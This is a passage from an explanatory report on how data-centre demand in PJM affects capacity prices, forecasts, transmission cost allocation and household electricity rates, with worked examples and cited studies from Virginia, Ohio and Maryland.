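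The association's description also puts "committed" data centres in the wrong group, since those with signed contracts but no building yet belong in the 61%. Its headline says that unbuilt data centres cost customers $47 billion over three years, but $47.2 billion was the entire cost of the three auctions. The monitor attributed $21.3 billion of that, or 45%, to demand above that of existing data centres.

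PJM was 6,517 MW short, so removing a much smaller group of data centres would have left the price at the cap, while removing the unbuilt group would have turned the shortage into a surplus. The gap between 61% and 4% therefore does not mean that a megawatt of existing demand costs less to serve.

The next table shows how Monitoring Analytics divides the data-centre demand in each forecast.

| Delivery year | Total data-centre demand | Already in PJM's historical data | Added by the forecast |
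|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 7,927 MW | 3,273 MW | 4,654 MW |
| 2026/2027 | 11,993 MW | 4,101 MW | 7,892 MW |
| 2027/2028 | 17,071 MW | 4,053 MW | 13,018 MW |

The last column probably includes some data centres that were already running when the 2027/2028 auction took place. PJM's metered data from four zones showed that data centres there drew about 8,170 MW at the July 2025 peak, five months before the auction. That is about 4,100 MW more than the existing demand in the bottom row. The 13,018 MW and the 61% therefore probably overstate the demand from data centres that were still unbuilt and its effect.

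### How accurate the forecasts have been

About eighteen months before the July 2025 peak, PJM forecast 7,927 MW of data centre demand for 2025/2026. The metered demand was slightly higher. The two figures may not cover exactly the same sites, but they are strong evidence against blaming the first big price jump on forecasts of data centres that were never built.

PJM's next forecast, from January 2025, was close for the AEP zone but too low for the Dominion zone. For July 2025, PJM predicted 1,761 MW of data-centre demand in the AEP zone, and actual demand was 1,726 MW. In the Dominion zone, it predicted 4,970 MW, and actual demand was 12% higher, at 5,563 MW.

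A forecast made six months ahead is fairly easy to get right, however, because most of the buildings already exist. For the 2027/2028 forecast to be right, data-centre demand must more than double in two years. PJM also expects Dominion's share of that demand to fall from 68% in 2025 to 36% in 2030, so more of the forecast will depend on places where utilities have little experience of data centres.

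### How PJM has revised its forecasts

PJM's 2025 forecast showed summer peak demand growing by about 32 GW by 2030, with 93% to 94% of the increase coming from data centres, according to Enki AI's industry blog post *PJM Grid Constraint, 32 GW Data Center Demand, FERC Mandates*. That share is about 30 GW.

In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast summer peak by 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*. Stricter vetting of large loads was only part of the reason. For 2026, large loads accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the 1.6% cut, and a weaker economic outlook accounted for another 0.5.

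The same forecast raised expected annual growth over ten years from 3.1% to 3.6%, which would bring the summer peak to about 222 GW in 2036. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the near-term cuts reflected "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand", Utility Dive reported. By August 2026, PJM was saying that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

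In *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more optimistic. It took the January forecast cut as a sign that the test for firm projects was working, and suggested that the 2027/2028 shortage could become a surplus. It applied a cut of 4,400 MW to that delivery year, but Power Magazine and Utility Dive give that figure for summer 2028, which is in the next delivery year. Utility Dive puts the cut for summer 2027 at about 4 GW and the remaining shortfall at about 2.6 GW. The next auction, in July 2026, used the lower forecast and still left PJM 6,831 MW short.

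Utilities lowered their own forecasts later in 2026. Jefferies then estimated that PJM's backstop procurement could shrink from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

The PJM filing behind this estimate dates from 29 October 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM's notice of the filing, does not mention 630 MW. It says PJM will recalculate the 6,831 MW shortfall after utilities report new figures for large loads, and will set the final target on 28 April 2027. PJM will also subtract any qualifying capacity that large customers have arranged privately. The 630 MW is therefore an analyst's low estimate, and the actual purchase could be larger.

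A much smaller percentage cut in forecast data-centre demand would be enough to reduce the purchase by 91%, from 6,831 MW to 630 MW. PJM needs about 156,000 MW of capacity for 2028/2029, and the shortfall is the small difference between that requirement and the available supply. Lowering the requirement by 4% would therefore remove nearly all of the shortfall.

The lower forecasts would probably not have changed the price for 2028/2029. PJM would still have been 630 MW short, so its demand curve would have kept the price at the cap. The lower forecasts may also come too late for the next auction, due on 9 December. PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page shows that PJM issued its latest full forecast in January 2026 and that the next is due in January 2027.

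### The dispute over Ohio's forecasts

Critics say Ohio's forecasts rely too heavily on ambitious plans for data centres and put upward pressure on bills, according to Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* (September 2026). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has also complained that utilities' forecasts are inaccurate and hard to check. Its members have a direct interest because factories pay for capacity too.

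The critics' most useful evidence is demand so far. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has long studied data centres' electricity use, compared demand in four large Ohio utility areas from January to July of each year from 2019 to 2026. He told the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy conference that only AEP Ohio's area had seen significant growth, and he called explosive growth a local phenomenon that media attention had exaggerated (Koomey, 2026, *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*).

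Demand outside AEP Ohio's area has been flat, so forecasts of rapid growth there depend almost entirely on projects with no local track record. Flat demand in the past does not rule out a new data centre opening next year. The January 2026 revision changed the outlook differently for each part of the state.

| PJM zone | Area of Ohio | Change in forecast peak for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| AEP | Columbus and other areas, plus parts of several other states | −3.7 GW (−10.4%) |
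| ATSI | FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities, plus part of Pennsylvania | −1.2 GW (−8.1%) |
| Dayton | AES Ohio | +1.0 GW (+27%) |

The AEP and ATSI cuts support the critics, because they suggest the previous forecasts were too high. The Dayton increase is harder to judge. PJM had no historical data on large loads there, and the extra gigawatt equals more than a quarter of the peak it had previously forecast for the whole zone.

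AEP can defend its forecasts better than the other Ohio utilities can. Its forecast for July 2025 was only 2% too high, and it discounts uncertain projects before sending its figures to PJM. For the 2026 forecast, PJM found that AEP had already cut its non-firm total to less than half of the requests it was receiving, and accepted that total. PJM also let AEP assume that data centres would use more than 70% of their requested capacity, because the utility had historical data to support this. However, PJM required AEP to forecast slower growth for its non-firm projects.

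Discounting data centres' requests for power by more than half looks reasonable, given that requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half once the state adopted stricter terms. But even with a reasonable average discount, planners can still be wrong about which projects will go ahead, and they need to know that to decide where to build power lines.

FirstEnergy and AES Ohio have less evidence to support their forecasts. PJM predicted 56 MW of data-centre demand in FirstEnergy's ATSI zone for July 2025, but had no metered data to compare it with. The utilities' defence is that PJM applied its standard checks. It counted FirstEnergy's projects as firm only if they had contracts or were already under construction, and AES Ohio's only if they had committed to take service. It left non-firm projects in both zones out of the forecast for years before 2030.

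Ohio's utilities also have reasons to prefer a high forecast. They earn a return on the lines they build, and people are more likely to blame them for a shortage than for a surplus. R Street notes that utilities in states like Ohio have used recent auction results to argue that regulators should let them own power plants again. These incentives are a good reason for someone other than the utilities to check the forecasts, though they don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

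An error of 1,000 or 2,000 MW in Ohio's forecasts made no difference to the capacity price for 2028/2029. PJM would have needed to forecast about 7,300 MW less peak demand across its whole region just to remove the shortage, and the price would probably still have been at the cap. An error of that size in Ohio matters more for power lines within the state, or when supply and demand in the regional market are close to balance.

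### Which mistake costs more

If the forecast is too high, customers overpay for capacity. If none of the forecast growth arrived, the waste for 2027/2028 would be about $6.2 billion across PJM, or almost $8 a month for an Ohio household that draws 2 kW at the peak. The actual waste should be much smaller, because some of the forecast data centres are already running and others are under construction.

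*The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (Hunkler, 2026), an article published by the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank, cites separate analyses that suggest PJM has overstated demand growth to 2029 by up to half. It warns that overbuilding could lock in billions of dollars of unnecessary costs. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents households in that state, warned that if data-centre companies suffer heavy losses, other customers may have to pay for equipment the companies no longer need.

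If the forecast is too low, PJM may not have enough power on the hottest or coldest days. Data centres can add a gigawatt of demand within 12 to 18 months, much faster than developers can build the plants to supply it, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). Supply also depends on projects that may never open. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of power projects that had signed connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants.

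PJM argues that the demand is real and that each recent forecast has confirmed the same upward trend. However, the forecasts are not independent of one another, since they rely on many of the same utilities and projects. Metered demand in Dominion's zone is better evidence, because it grew faster than PJM expected.

An extra margin of capacity is often worth paying for, because a blackout can cost far more. The case for it is strongest when the extra spending buys more capacity, but in the recent auctions it mostly raised the price of capacity that PJM would have bought anyway.

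With long-term purchases, however, a high forecast can lead PJM to buy too much. The backstop contracts could last up to 15 years, at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. Buying 6,831 MW at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, while 630 MW would cost about $130 million. Waiting for the utilities' new figures before setting the target is therefore sensible, even though it delays new supply.

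The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objects partly to who takes the risk, and wrote that other customers should not be "a free source of insurance for data centers". A data-centre company knows far more than a household about whether its project will go ahead, and it can cancel or delay the project. If the company had to pay for the capacity reserved for it, it would also have a reason to give the utility a realistic estimate of how much it needs.

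### Whether customers can get the money back

Customers cannot expect a refund of capacity payments if the forecast proves too high, because each auction fixes what sellers will receive and a later forecast does not change that amount. The monitor calls the effect of data centres on past auctions "irreversible" and says customers will be paying for it through May 2028. The price for 2028/2029 is now fixed too, so the effect will last at least another year.

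Before a delivery year begins, PJM holds smaller follow-up auctions, called incremental auctions, to buy more capacity or release some that it no longer needs. PJM's *2026/2027 RPM Third Incremental Auction Results* (2026) covers one held about three months before the delivery year. If PJM releases capacity, customers can recover only what buyers will pay for it, which may be much less than the original price. They still pay the higher price for all the capacity that PJM keeps.

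PJM is short of capacity for 2027/2028, so a lower forecast would have to eliminate that shortage before PJM had any spare capacity to release. The power company NRG (2025) told investors that a follow-up auction for that year was due in February 2027. If PJM is still short by then, it will look to buy more capacity.

Power lines and utility-owned plants are harder to adjust, because customers may pay for them over decades. If a data centre never opens, its developer owes the utility only what contracts or rates require. The remaining customers pay the rest, unless another large user takes the data centre's place or regulators make shareholders absorb the loss.

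## Who pays for the power lines and plants built to serve data centres?

Customers pay for almost everything a regulated utility builds. The utility adds up its yearly costs, divides them among groups such as households, shops and large industrial users under rules known as cost allocation, and sets rates to collect each group's share. Regulators try to charge each group for the costs it causes, but one power line can serve all of them, so there is rarely a single correct way to divide its cost. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard Law School report, quotes the economist James Bonbright, who wrote in 1961 of "notorious disagreements among the experts" over the best method.

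Many utilities divide the cost of lines and power plants among customer groups according to coincident peak, which Fortune (2026) defines as the amount a group uses when total use is highest. The grid has to be big enough for that moment, so this is a reasonable way to share the cost of equipment that everyone needs, but much less reasonable for equipment that only one customer needs.

### A $100 million substation

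Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation for a single 300 MW data centre. Repaying the investment and covering profit, tax and upkeep costs $12 million a year. Demand on the system peaks at 10,000 MW, and 2.5 million households account for half of that peak, at 2 kW each.

| Customers | Share of peak | Yearly cost if everyone shares the substation | Yearly cost if the data centre pays directly |
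|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 50% | $6.00 million | $0 |
| Other customers | 47% | $5.64 million | $0 |
| The data centre | 3% | $0.36 million | $12 million |

Each household would pay 20 cents a month for the shared substation, which few would notice. Ten such data centres, each with its own substation, would cost a household about $1.60 a month. Many real connections cost $25 million to $100 million, according to *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts* (Jacobs, 2025).

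The utility could also ask the data centre for the whole $100 million up front, as a contribution in aid of construction. Other customers would then owe nothing for the substation, even if the data centre closed after a year. But the utility would earn no profit on the substation.

When customers share the cost by coincident peak, a data centre can reduce its share by drawing less power from the grid during the peak hour. If the data centre in the example ran its own generators during that hour and took only 100 MW from the grid, it would pay about $122,000 a year for the substation instead of $360,000, and other customers would pay the difference. Its share of every other cost that the utility divides this way would also fall.

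Martin and Peskoe accept that cutting peak demand can save everyone money if the utility then builds a smaller grid. But they object that utilities are building for data centres to run at full power at all times.

There is little sign that data centres in Virginia are cutting their use of grid power at peak times on a large scale. Those in Dominion's zone drew more power at the July 2025 peak than PJM had forecast. Nearly all of the state's data centres had diesel generators that regulators allowed to run only in emergencies and for maintenance, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC).

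### From the data centre's gate to the regional grid

A large data centre may need its own connection, stronger lines nearby, and regional lines that bring in power from farther away. Different rules apply to each.

JLARC found that the minimum payments in data centres' contracts with Dominion cover the full cost of the distribution substations that serve them. Data centres also pay directly for extras such as a spare connection. Virginia's customer-owned electric cooperatives charge data centres for new substations during construction.

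However, a connection can also include high-voltage equipment that counts as transmission, and utilities usually spread the cost of that equipment across all their customers. Martin and Peskoe describe a $23 million project that Virginia's largest utility proposed in July 2024 for one new data centre. The state commission's staff found that without the data centre the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time". The utility still planned to recover the cost through its general transmission rates, and households pay about half of what those rates collect. Virginia's commission changed how it treats some direct connections in the summer of 2026.

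JLARC and the utilities' critics can both be right about connections, because a data centre may pay for its own substation while other customers help pay for the line that feeds it.

The cost of reinforcing existing lines is harder to charge to one customer, because others already use them. Under a contract that FERC approved in December 2024, a data centre agreed to pay AES Ohio immediately for the new equipment that would connect it to the grid. AES would add the cost of upgrading existing lines to the transmission rates that everyone pays, and a separate state tariff was supposed to recover that cost from the data centre over time. The data centre would still owe the money if it never opened or used too little power.

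The Ohio Consumers' Counsel protested that the wording protecting other customers was "unacceptably ambiguous". FERC called the objection premature and said the office could raise it in later cases. The dispute was partly about timing, because other customers could pay for the upgrades first and then depend on a later process to get the money back.

Upgrades can also create costs that no one has assigned in advance. If a utility raises a line from 115 to 230 kilovolts to serve data centres, it may have to modify every substation on that line, including those that serve homes. JLARC could not estimate how much these changes would add to bills.

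A utility's customers usually pay the full cost of local transmission projects, because PJM charges the cost of each project to the zone where it is built. PJM divides the cost of large regional lines among many zones, so customers in one state can pay for lines that data centres in another state need.

### The $4.3 billion in local connections

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for clean energy, carried out and published the most detailed count of local projects. Its energy analyst, Mike Jacobs, went through the slides that utilities present to a PJM committee when they plan local transmission. Each set gives the customer's demand, the proposed equipment, the cost and a tracking number. Jacobs picked out the projects needed only to connect data centres and used their tracking numbers to trace them into PJM's regional plan. The costs then pass from the plan into transmission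 rates.

One project in Maryland, for example, was for a single customer that wanted 300 MW as soon as possible. FirstEnergy proposed two pieces of work for the project, costing $20.8 million and $14.6 million. PJM's committee can comment on such projects, but they do not need its approval.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Connection Costs* (2025) counts more than 150 of these projects from 2022 to 2024 in seven PJM states, at a cost of about $5 billion. Utilities proposed 130 of them in 2024, at a cost of $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 projects costing $1.99 billion, or 46% of that year's total cost, and Ohio had 37 costing $1.30 billion, or 30%. The other five states were Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and West Virginia.

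Utilities described only six of the 130 projects as paid for by the customer. According to the study, data centres may have helped pay for some of the others, but utilities did not credit any such payments when they calculated transmission rates.

The $4.3 billion that the study says utilities passed on to customers in 2024 is the cost of building the projects. Customers repay such costs over decades, so the full amount did not appear on that year's bills. At the 12% a year used in the substation example, they would pay about $520 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) describes the $4.3 billion as coming on top of $9.3 billion in capacity costs for 2025/2026, but the two figures should not be added because the $9.3 billion is a charge for one year.

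At the same 12%, Virginia's projects would cost about $239 million a year. If households paid 55% of that, which is their share of Dominion's transmission costs, and all of Dominion's 2.8 million customers were households, each would pay roughly $4 a month. That would be a substantial addition to the $19.39 a month a Dominion household paid for transmission in July 2025. The estimate is rough, partly because some of the projects may serve other utilities' customers.

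It is also a gross cost, because the study counts what utilities spend on data centres but does not subtract what data centres pay in transmission charges. Data centres are among the customers who share the cost, so they help to pay for each other's connections and for the older grid. According to the study, however, the revenue from their transmission charges may not help households. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, said its revenue from data centres lowers rates only for the largest class of customers.

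According to E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*, the count is also limited because it is based on brief descriptions of planned projects. Some of these projects may change or never go ahead. These weaknesses affect the total more than the main finding that utilities routinely put the cost of connecting a single data centre into rates that everyone pays.

In *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, Jacobs (2026) puts the count for eight states at $4.6 billion for 2024 and $3.1 billion for 2025. Jacobs also criticises utilities for treating deposits and minimum payments as a solution. These make a data centre more likely to pay its bill, but the bill may still leave out most of the cost of connecting it.

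### Regional lines and the neighbours who help to pay

Utility Dive reported that PJM's board approved about $5 billion of regional projects in December 2023, which PJM said were needed because of data-centre growth and power plant retirements. In February 2025 the board approved a net increase of $7.7 billion in transmission projects, according to PJM (2025). It approved another $11.8 billion a year later.

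PJM assigned about half of the cost of the 2023 plan to Virginia's utilities and 10% to Maryland's, and divided the rest among utilities across the region. It allocates half of the cost by peak demand and half by expected benefits. Dominion's zone has only about 15% of PJM's peak demand, so the demand-based half gave it roughly 7.5% of the total. Virginia's share was so large mainly because PJM calculated, using a computer model, that most of the benefits would go there.

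State commissions then decide how much households pay. Dominion assigns households 55% of its transmission costs, and Maryland's three investor-owned utilities assign them an average of 66%. At those rates, Virginia's households pay about $27.50 of every $100 in the 2023 plan, and Maryland's pay about $6.60. Martin and Peskoe argue that this breaks the principle of charging customers for the costs they cause, because households did not create the need for the lines.

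PJM's rules are based on the assumption that a stronger regional network benefits everyone, by making supply more reliable and letting cheaper power reach more places. Martin and Peskoe accept that lines built for data centres can have these benefits, but question whether the benefits are large enough to justify the charge when the lines are built for a few customers.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked FERC in May to find PJM's method of sharing these costs unjust and unreasonable. The office says more than $22 billion of projects in PJM's last three regional plans are needed overwhelmingly because of data centres. It estimates that Maryland's customers will pay $1.6 billion for them over ten years, mostly to serve data centres in other states. Eighty Maryland lawmakers support the complaint, according to Utility Dive.

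PJM also gives other reasons for the lines. The American Public Power Association reported that, for the 2026 plan, these included new power plants in southern Virginia, delays to offshore wind in New Jersey and greater flows of power towards the east. Data centre growth is a large part of the reason for each plan, but it does not account for all of the $22 billion.

Ron Nelson, a consultant who supported Maryland's earlier protest against the 2023 plan, proposed using forecasts of demand in 2028 to identify which lines Virginia's data centres made necessary. PJM could then charge Virginia for those lines, on the grounds that its policies attracted the industry, S&P Global reported. Virginia does encourage data centres with a sales tax exemption, which saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to JLARC. But Nelson's method would charge everyone in a state, and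 the state's commission would still have to decide how much data centres should pay.

When regional costs are shared by demand, each utility's share adjusts to some extent as data centres open. If AEP's data-centre customers use more power, AEP's share of PJM's demand rises, and so does its share of regional costs. But if AEP builds lines for data centres that never open, its share does not rise to match, and customers elsewhere pay more. Neighbouring utilities raised this problem when AEP Ohio proposed special terms for data centres. A data centre's contract with AEP Ohio can protect that utility's customers but leave customers of neighbouring utilities exposed to these costs.

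News reports about regional plans often name the company that will build the lines, but other companies' customers may pay part of the cost. Dominion won about $4.8 billion of projects in the 2026 plan. Customers in other zones will pay part of that, and Dominion's customers will pay for some lines that other companies build. The plan also includes a 765-kilovolt line from Greentown, Indiana, to Marysville, Ohio, northwest of Columbus. The line and two of its stations would cost about $1.08 billion, based on figures in PJM (2025).

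The plan's regional projects may cost more than the $9.3 billion their developers estimated. An independent estimate was $10.2 billion, 10% higher. Regulators often let utilities charge customers for overruns, so households also share that risk.

### Average cost and the cost of the next unit

A data centre can pay the same rate as every other large customer and still make electricity more expensive for all of them. Utilities normally charge for the average cost of the system, including both old and new equipment. When the cost of serving additional demand, called marginal cost, is higher than that average, the average rises.

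Suppose a utility has 10,000 MW of power plants that cost $1 billion a year, or $100 per kilowatt. Data centres need another 1,000 MW, and new plants cost $200 per kilowatt, which adds $200 million a year. The utility now pays $1.2 billion for 11,000 MW, an average of about $109 per kilowatt. Data centres pay that average, so they cover about $109 million of the $200 million they added. Other customers pay the remaining $91 million, which raises their power plant costs by about 9%.

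The opposite happens if the utility has spare plants. If serving the data centres adds only $20 million a year to its costs, the average cost falls to about $93 per kilowatt. Data centres still pay that average, $93 million in total, so other customers save $73 million.

Adding large customers has often been good for everyone. JLARC says new factories did not raise other customers' costs in the past, because they arrived gradually and the grid had room for them. PJM is now short of capacity, and new gas plants have become much more expensive. Both make it more likely that the next unit of electricity will cost more than the average.

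### What JLARC found in Virginia

JLARC concluded, in a study funded by the state of Virginia, that data centres were paying the full cost of serving them under current rates. It hired the consultancy E3 to analyse rates at Dominion and two cooperatives. E3 independently calculated how much each group of customers should pay and compared this with what the utilities charged.

E3's results for Dominion were close to the company's own, and JLARC described the differences as small. E3 assigned households 40% of generation costs and 53% of transmission costs, while Dominion assigned them 41% and 55%. By E3's estimate, the class that includes most data centres should have paid 18% of transmission costs but paid 16%. Lowering the household share from 55% to 53% would cut a household's monthly transmission charge of $19.39 by about 70 cents, although rounding makes the exact figure uncertain.

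E3's finding is good evidence against a large hidden subsidy in Dominion's 2024 rates. But E3 only checked whether Dominion divided its costs fairly, so the finding does not show whether those costs would have been lower without data centres. It also predates the June 2025 price jump and most of the spending in PJM's recent regional plans.

The table shows JLARC's projections of how much future growth in data-centre demand would add to the monthly bill of a Dominion household that uses 1,000 kWh. The amounts are in 2024 dollars and are given both with and without meeting Virginia's Clean Economy Act.

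| Growth in demand | Clean Economy Act | Increase by 2030 | Increase by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as customers want | Met | $23 | $37 |
| As fast as customers want | Not met | $22 | $33 |
| Half as much | Met | $7 | $14 |
| Half as much | Not met | $6 | $14 |

Generation and transmission cost about $90 a month in 2023, so these increases amount to 16% to 41% by 2040. The pace of growth affects the increases far more than the clean-energy law, which adds at most $4.

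The upper figures assume a pace of construction that JLARC considered very difficult to achieve. Even with half the growth, the region would need 80% to 90% more generating capacity and 36% more transmission capacity by 2040. Slower construction might not keep bills low, because a shortage of power would raise market prices.

The projections leave out distribution and many local transmission projects, so they understate the full effect. But they also assume that regulators will keep dividing costs the same way, and Virginia has since created a separate rate class for very large users, which could shift more of the cost to data centres. JLARC warned that a separate class would not be enough unless regulators also assigned it a larger share of the cost of new plants and lines.

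Rates can also become outdated when demand grows quickly. In JLARC's example, a utility sets rates assuming that households cause 55% of costs, but data centres grow so fast that households' true share falls to 52% before the next review. Households overpay until regulators update the rates. JLARC notes that forecasting errors can also cause households to underpay.

Another risk is that Virginia lets some large customers buy power from a competing supplier. If they leave after Dominion has built plants to serve them, the remaining customers have to cover more of the cost. Dominion estimated that if every eligible customer left, others would pay over $600 million more a year, or about $12.50 a month for a typical household. Few data centres had switched suppliers when JLARC reported, so this is a worst-case estimate.

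### Surplus revenue and hidden discounts

Amazon paid E3 to study its data centres at four utilities, including Dominion. According to a summary by Beer and colleagues in a report for the Data Center Coalition, E3 compared what each site paid with the extra cost of serving it and found that the sites at least covered that cost. They left an average surplus of $3.4 million, which could reduce other customers' rates. E3 projected a surplus of up to $6.1 million per 100 MW in 2030.

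Spread over Dominion's 2.8 million customers, $3.4 million would be worth about $1.20 each per year. A larger problem is that the projections treat each site separately and omit changes in supply and demand across the grid, including the combined effect of many data centres on the capacity price. The study can help show whether a particular customer covers the cost of serving it, but not how the whole industry affects bills.

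The same consultancy worked for Virginia's legislature, Amazon and an industry group. Its conclusions are compatible because the Amazon study covered individual sites, while the JLARC study covered all the growth together.

Beer and colleagues say there is no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidised data centres in the past. They disagree with Martin and Peskoe partly over what counts as a subsidy. Beer and colleagues define cost shifting as charging a group for more than the costs it causes, and do not treat a general rise in rates as proof of it. They would not automatically call the $91 million in the power-plant example a cost shift, though a household pays the same extra amount whether or not it is called one. Martin and Peskoe think the practice of averaging costs needs to change when a utility expands mainly for a few very large companies.

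Martin and Peskoe's report lists no outside sponsor. Much of it concerns special contracts, in which a utility negotiates a price with one customer instead of charging its standard rate. If that price doesn't cover the utility's costs, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from its other customers when it next asks for a rate increase.

A review of 40 state cases about special contracts with data centres found that regulators often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Utilities usually asked to keep the terms confidential, and few outside groups took part. Regulators were also under pressure not to drive away an investment that the governor might already have announced.

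The paper's clearest example of a hidden discount involves Duke Energy and a customer that was not a data centre. To keep the customer from moving to a cheaper supplier, Duke offered it a contract worth $325 million less than the existing one. Internal documents showed that Duke planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. The documents became public only because the competing supplier sued. The case shows that a utility can have the motive and the means to hide a discount, but not how often data centres receive one.

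Beer and colleagues reply that regulators can examine contracts the public cannot see. That is fair, but the strength of this safeguard depends on how carefully regulators examine them, and Martin and Peskoe's review gives reasons to doubt that they are careful enough. Secrecy also weakens the claim that there is no evidence of subsidies, because outsiders cannot check many of the prices. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that a data centre could be overpaying under a secret contract, but they think this is unlikely because it would put off new customers.

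Some data centres connect directly to an existing power plant and try to avoid paying for the grid. Exelon, which owns utilities but no power plants, estimated that one such deal would shift $58 million to $140 million in delivery charges to other customers. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, replied that other customers would lose only a possible future saving, because the data centre was not paying those charges before. Constellation's reply addresses Exelon's calculation but not the effect on the market. If a nuclear plant sells its output to a data centre instead of the grid, other customers have to replace that power, probably at a higher price.

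In Ohio, a special contract is called a reasonable arrangement and needs the state commission's approval. AEP Ohio and New Albany Data Center applied for one in 2023. They argued that without it, the data centre company could build its own substation and pay the cheaper rate for customers connected at high voltage, or leave AEP's territory altogether. Large customers can use alternatives like these to bargain for better terms, which households cannot do.

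The argument about secret contracts is weaker for Dominion, which charges data centres the standard rates for large customers and uses contracts to guarantee minimum payments. For Dominion's households, it matters more how regulators divide transmission costs and who pays when new power plants cost more than old ones.

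## Have states with more data centres seen higher rates?

States with more data centres have generally not seen higher rates. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, but its average household electricity price rose by only 3.1 cents per kWh in the five years to October 2025, according to *Retail rate trends in the US* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026). The national average rose by 4.0 cents and Ohio's by 4.5 cents.

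Beer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their review for the Data Center Coalition. They cite a chart by Bates White, an economic consultancy, that compares each state's growth in electricity use from 2019 to 2024 with its change in price. Texas and Virginia, where data centres drove much of the growth, had some of the smallest price increases. California and New York had the largest increases, although their electricity use fell.

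A chart of two variables cannot show cause, so these comparisons do not disprove the market monitor's estimate that data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of four capacity auctions, even though they seem to contradict it. California's three largest utilities, for example, spent more than $40 billion on wildfires in five years, so prices there would have risen sharply even without data centres. More useful studies try to separate the effect of demand from the effects of local causes such as wildfires.

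### How higher sales can lower rates

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kWh a year at an average price of 12 cents, which brings in $1.2 billion. It spends $700 million on wires, meters and other costs that barely change with sales, and $500 million on power at 5 cents per kWh. Data centres then buy another 1 billion kWh a year. The utility spends an extra $50 million a year on power and $20 million a year on new wires. Its costs rise to $1.27 billion, but it spreads them over 11 billion kWh, so the average price falls to 11.55 cents.

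Households gain only if the data centres pay more than the $70 million in costs they added. If all customers pay the new average of 11.55 cents per kWh, households save 0.45 cents per kWh. If the data centres pay 7 cents, which just covers their own costs, other customers still pay 12 cents. The average is the same in both cases, so a state's average rate can fall even when household rates do not.

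The saving also depends on the wholesale price of power. If the new demand raises that price from 5 to 5.5 cents per kWh, the utility pays $55 million more for its 11 billion kWh, and the average rate rises to 12.05 cents. In this example, a 9% rise in the wholesale price would cancel the saving.

Utilities often mention this saving. Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian company with very high fixed costs, estimates that each gigawatt of new demand can lower customers' bills by 1%, according to Beer and colleagues. A spokeswoman for AES Ohio made a similar argument about transmission in Dayton Daily News' *Data centers driving up regional electric costs, study finds*. But AES Ohio can spread only the cost of its wires over new demand, because the price its customers pay for supply depends on the market.

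### Electricity use and prices in 48 states

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) compared changes in electricity use and prices across the 48 contiguous states in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*. They work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which carried out the wider project with the consultancy Brattle. The US Department of Energy funded the project, according to Berkeley Lab and Brattle (2026).

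The researchers calculated how much each state's average electricity price across all customers changed from 2019 to 2024, after inflation. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others steady. Besides electricity use, the factors included rooftop solar, renewable-energy mandates, exposure to gas prices and a separate allowance for California.

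Real prices fell in 31 states and rose in 17. On average, a 10% increase in a state's electricity use was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, close to the 0.45 cents in the example above. The result largely held when the researchers changed the years or the other factors. They attribute it to the fact that much of the growth in utilities' costs came from repairing and replacing old wires, a cost that states with growing demand could spread more widely.

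The effect on residential prices alone was smaller, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. Commercial customers accounted for most of the growth in electricity use, and Wiser and colleagues say the usual ways of dividing costs have tended to favour these customers. The all-customer average can also fall simply because more of a state's electricity goes to large users on low rates, as in the 7-cent case above.

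The study measures all growth in electricity use, including growth from factories and new homes. In later slides, *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), the researchers from Berkeley Lab and Brattle note that a large data-centre presence did not seem to change the pattern. They also warn that the past may be a poor guide to the future, citing recent trends in PJM.

### A highway plan from 1947

Companies may build data centres in states where they expect power to stay cheap. States with more data centres would then tend to have lower prices, even if the data centres had no effect on prices. Economists try to solve this problem with an instrument, which is something that influences where data centres are built but has no other connection with electricity prices. If a lottery had decided which states got data centres, the lottery results would be an ideal instrument.

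*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tests whether states with more predicted data-centre capacity had lower household electricity prices from 2015 to 2024. The researchers predict each state's capacity from the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave it. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow highways, so states with more planned highway have tended to attract more data centres. Today's electricity prices could not have influenced the 1947 plan. The test adjusts for population, economic output and region.

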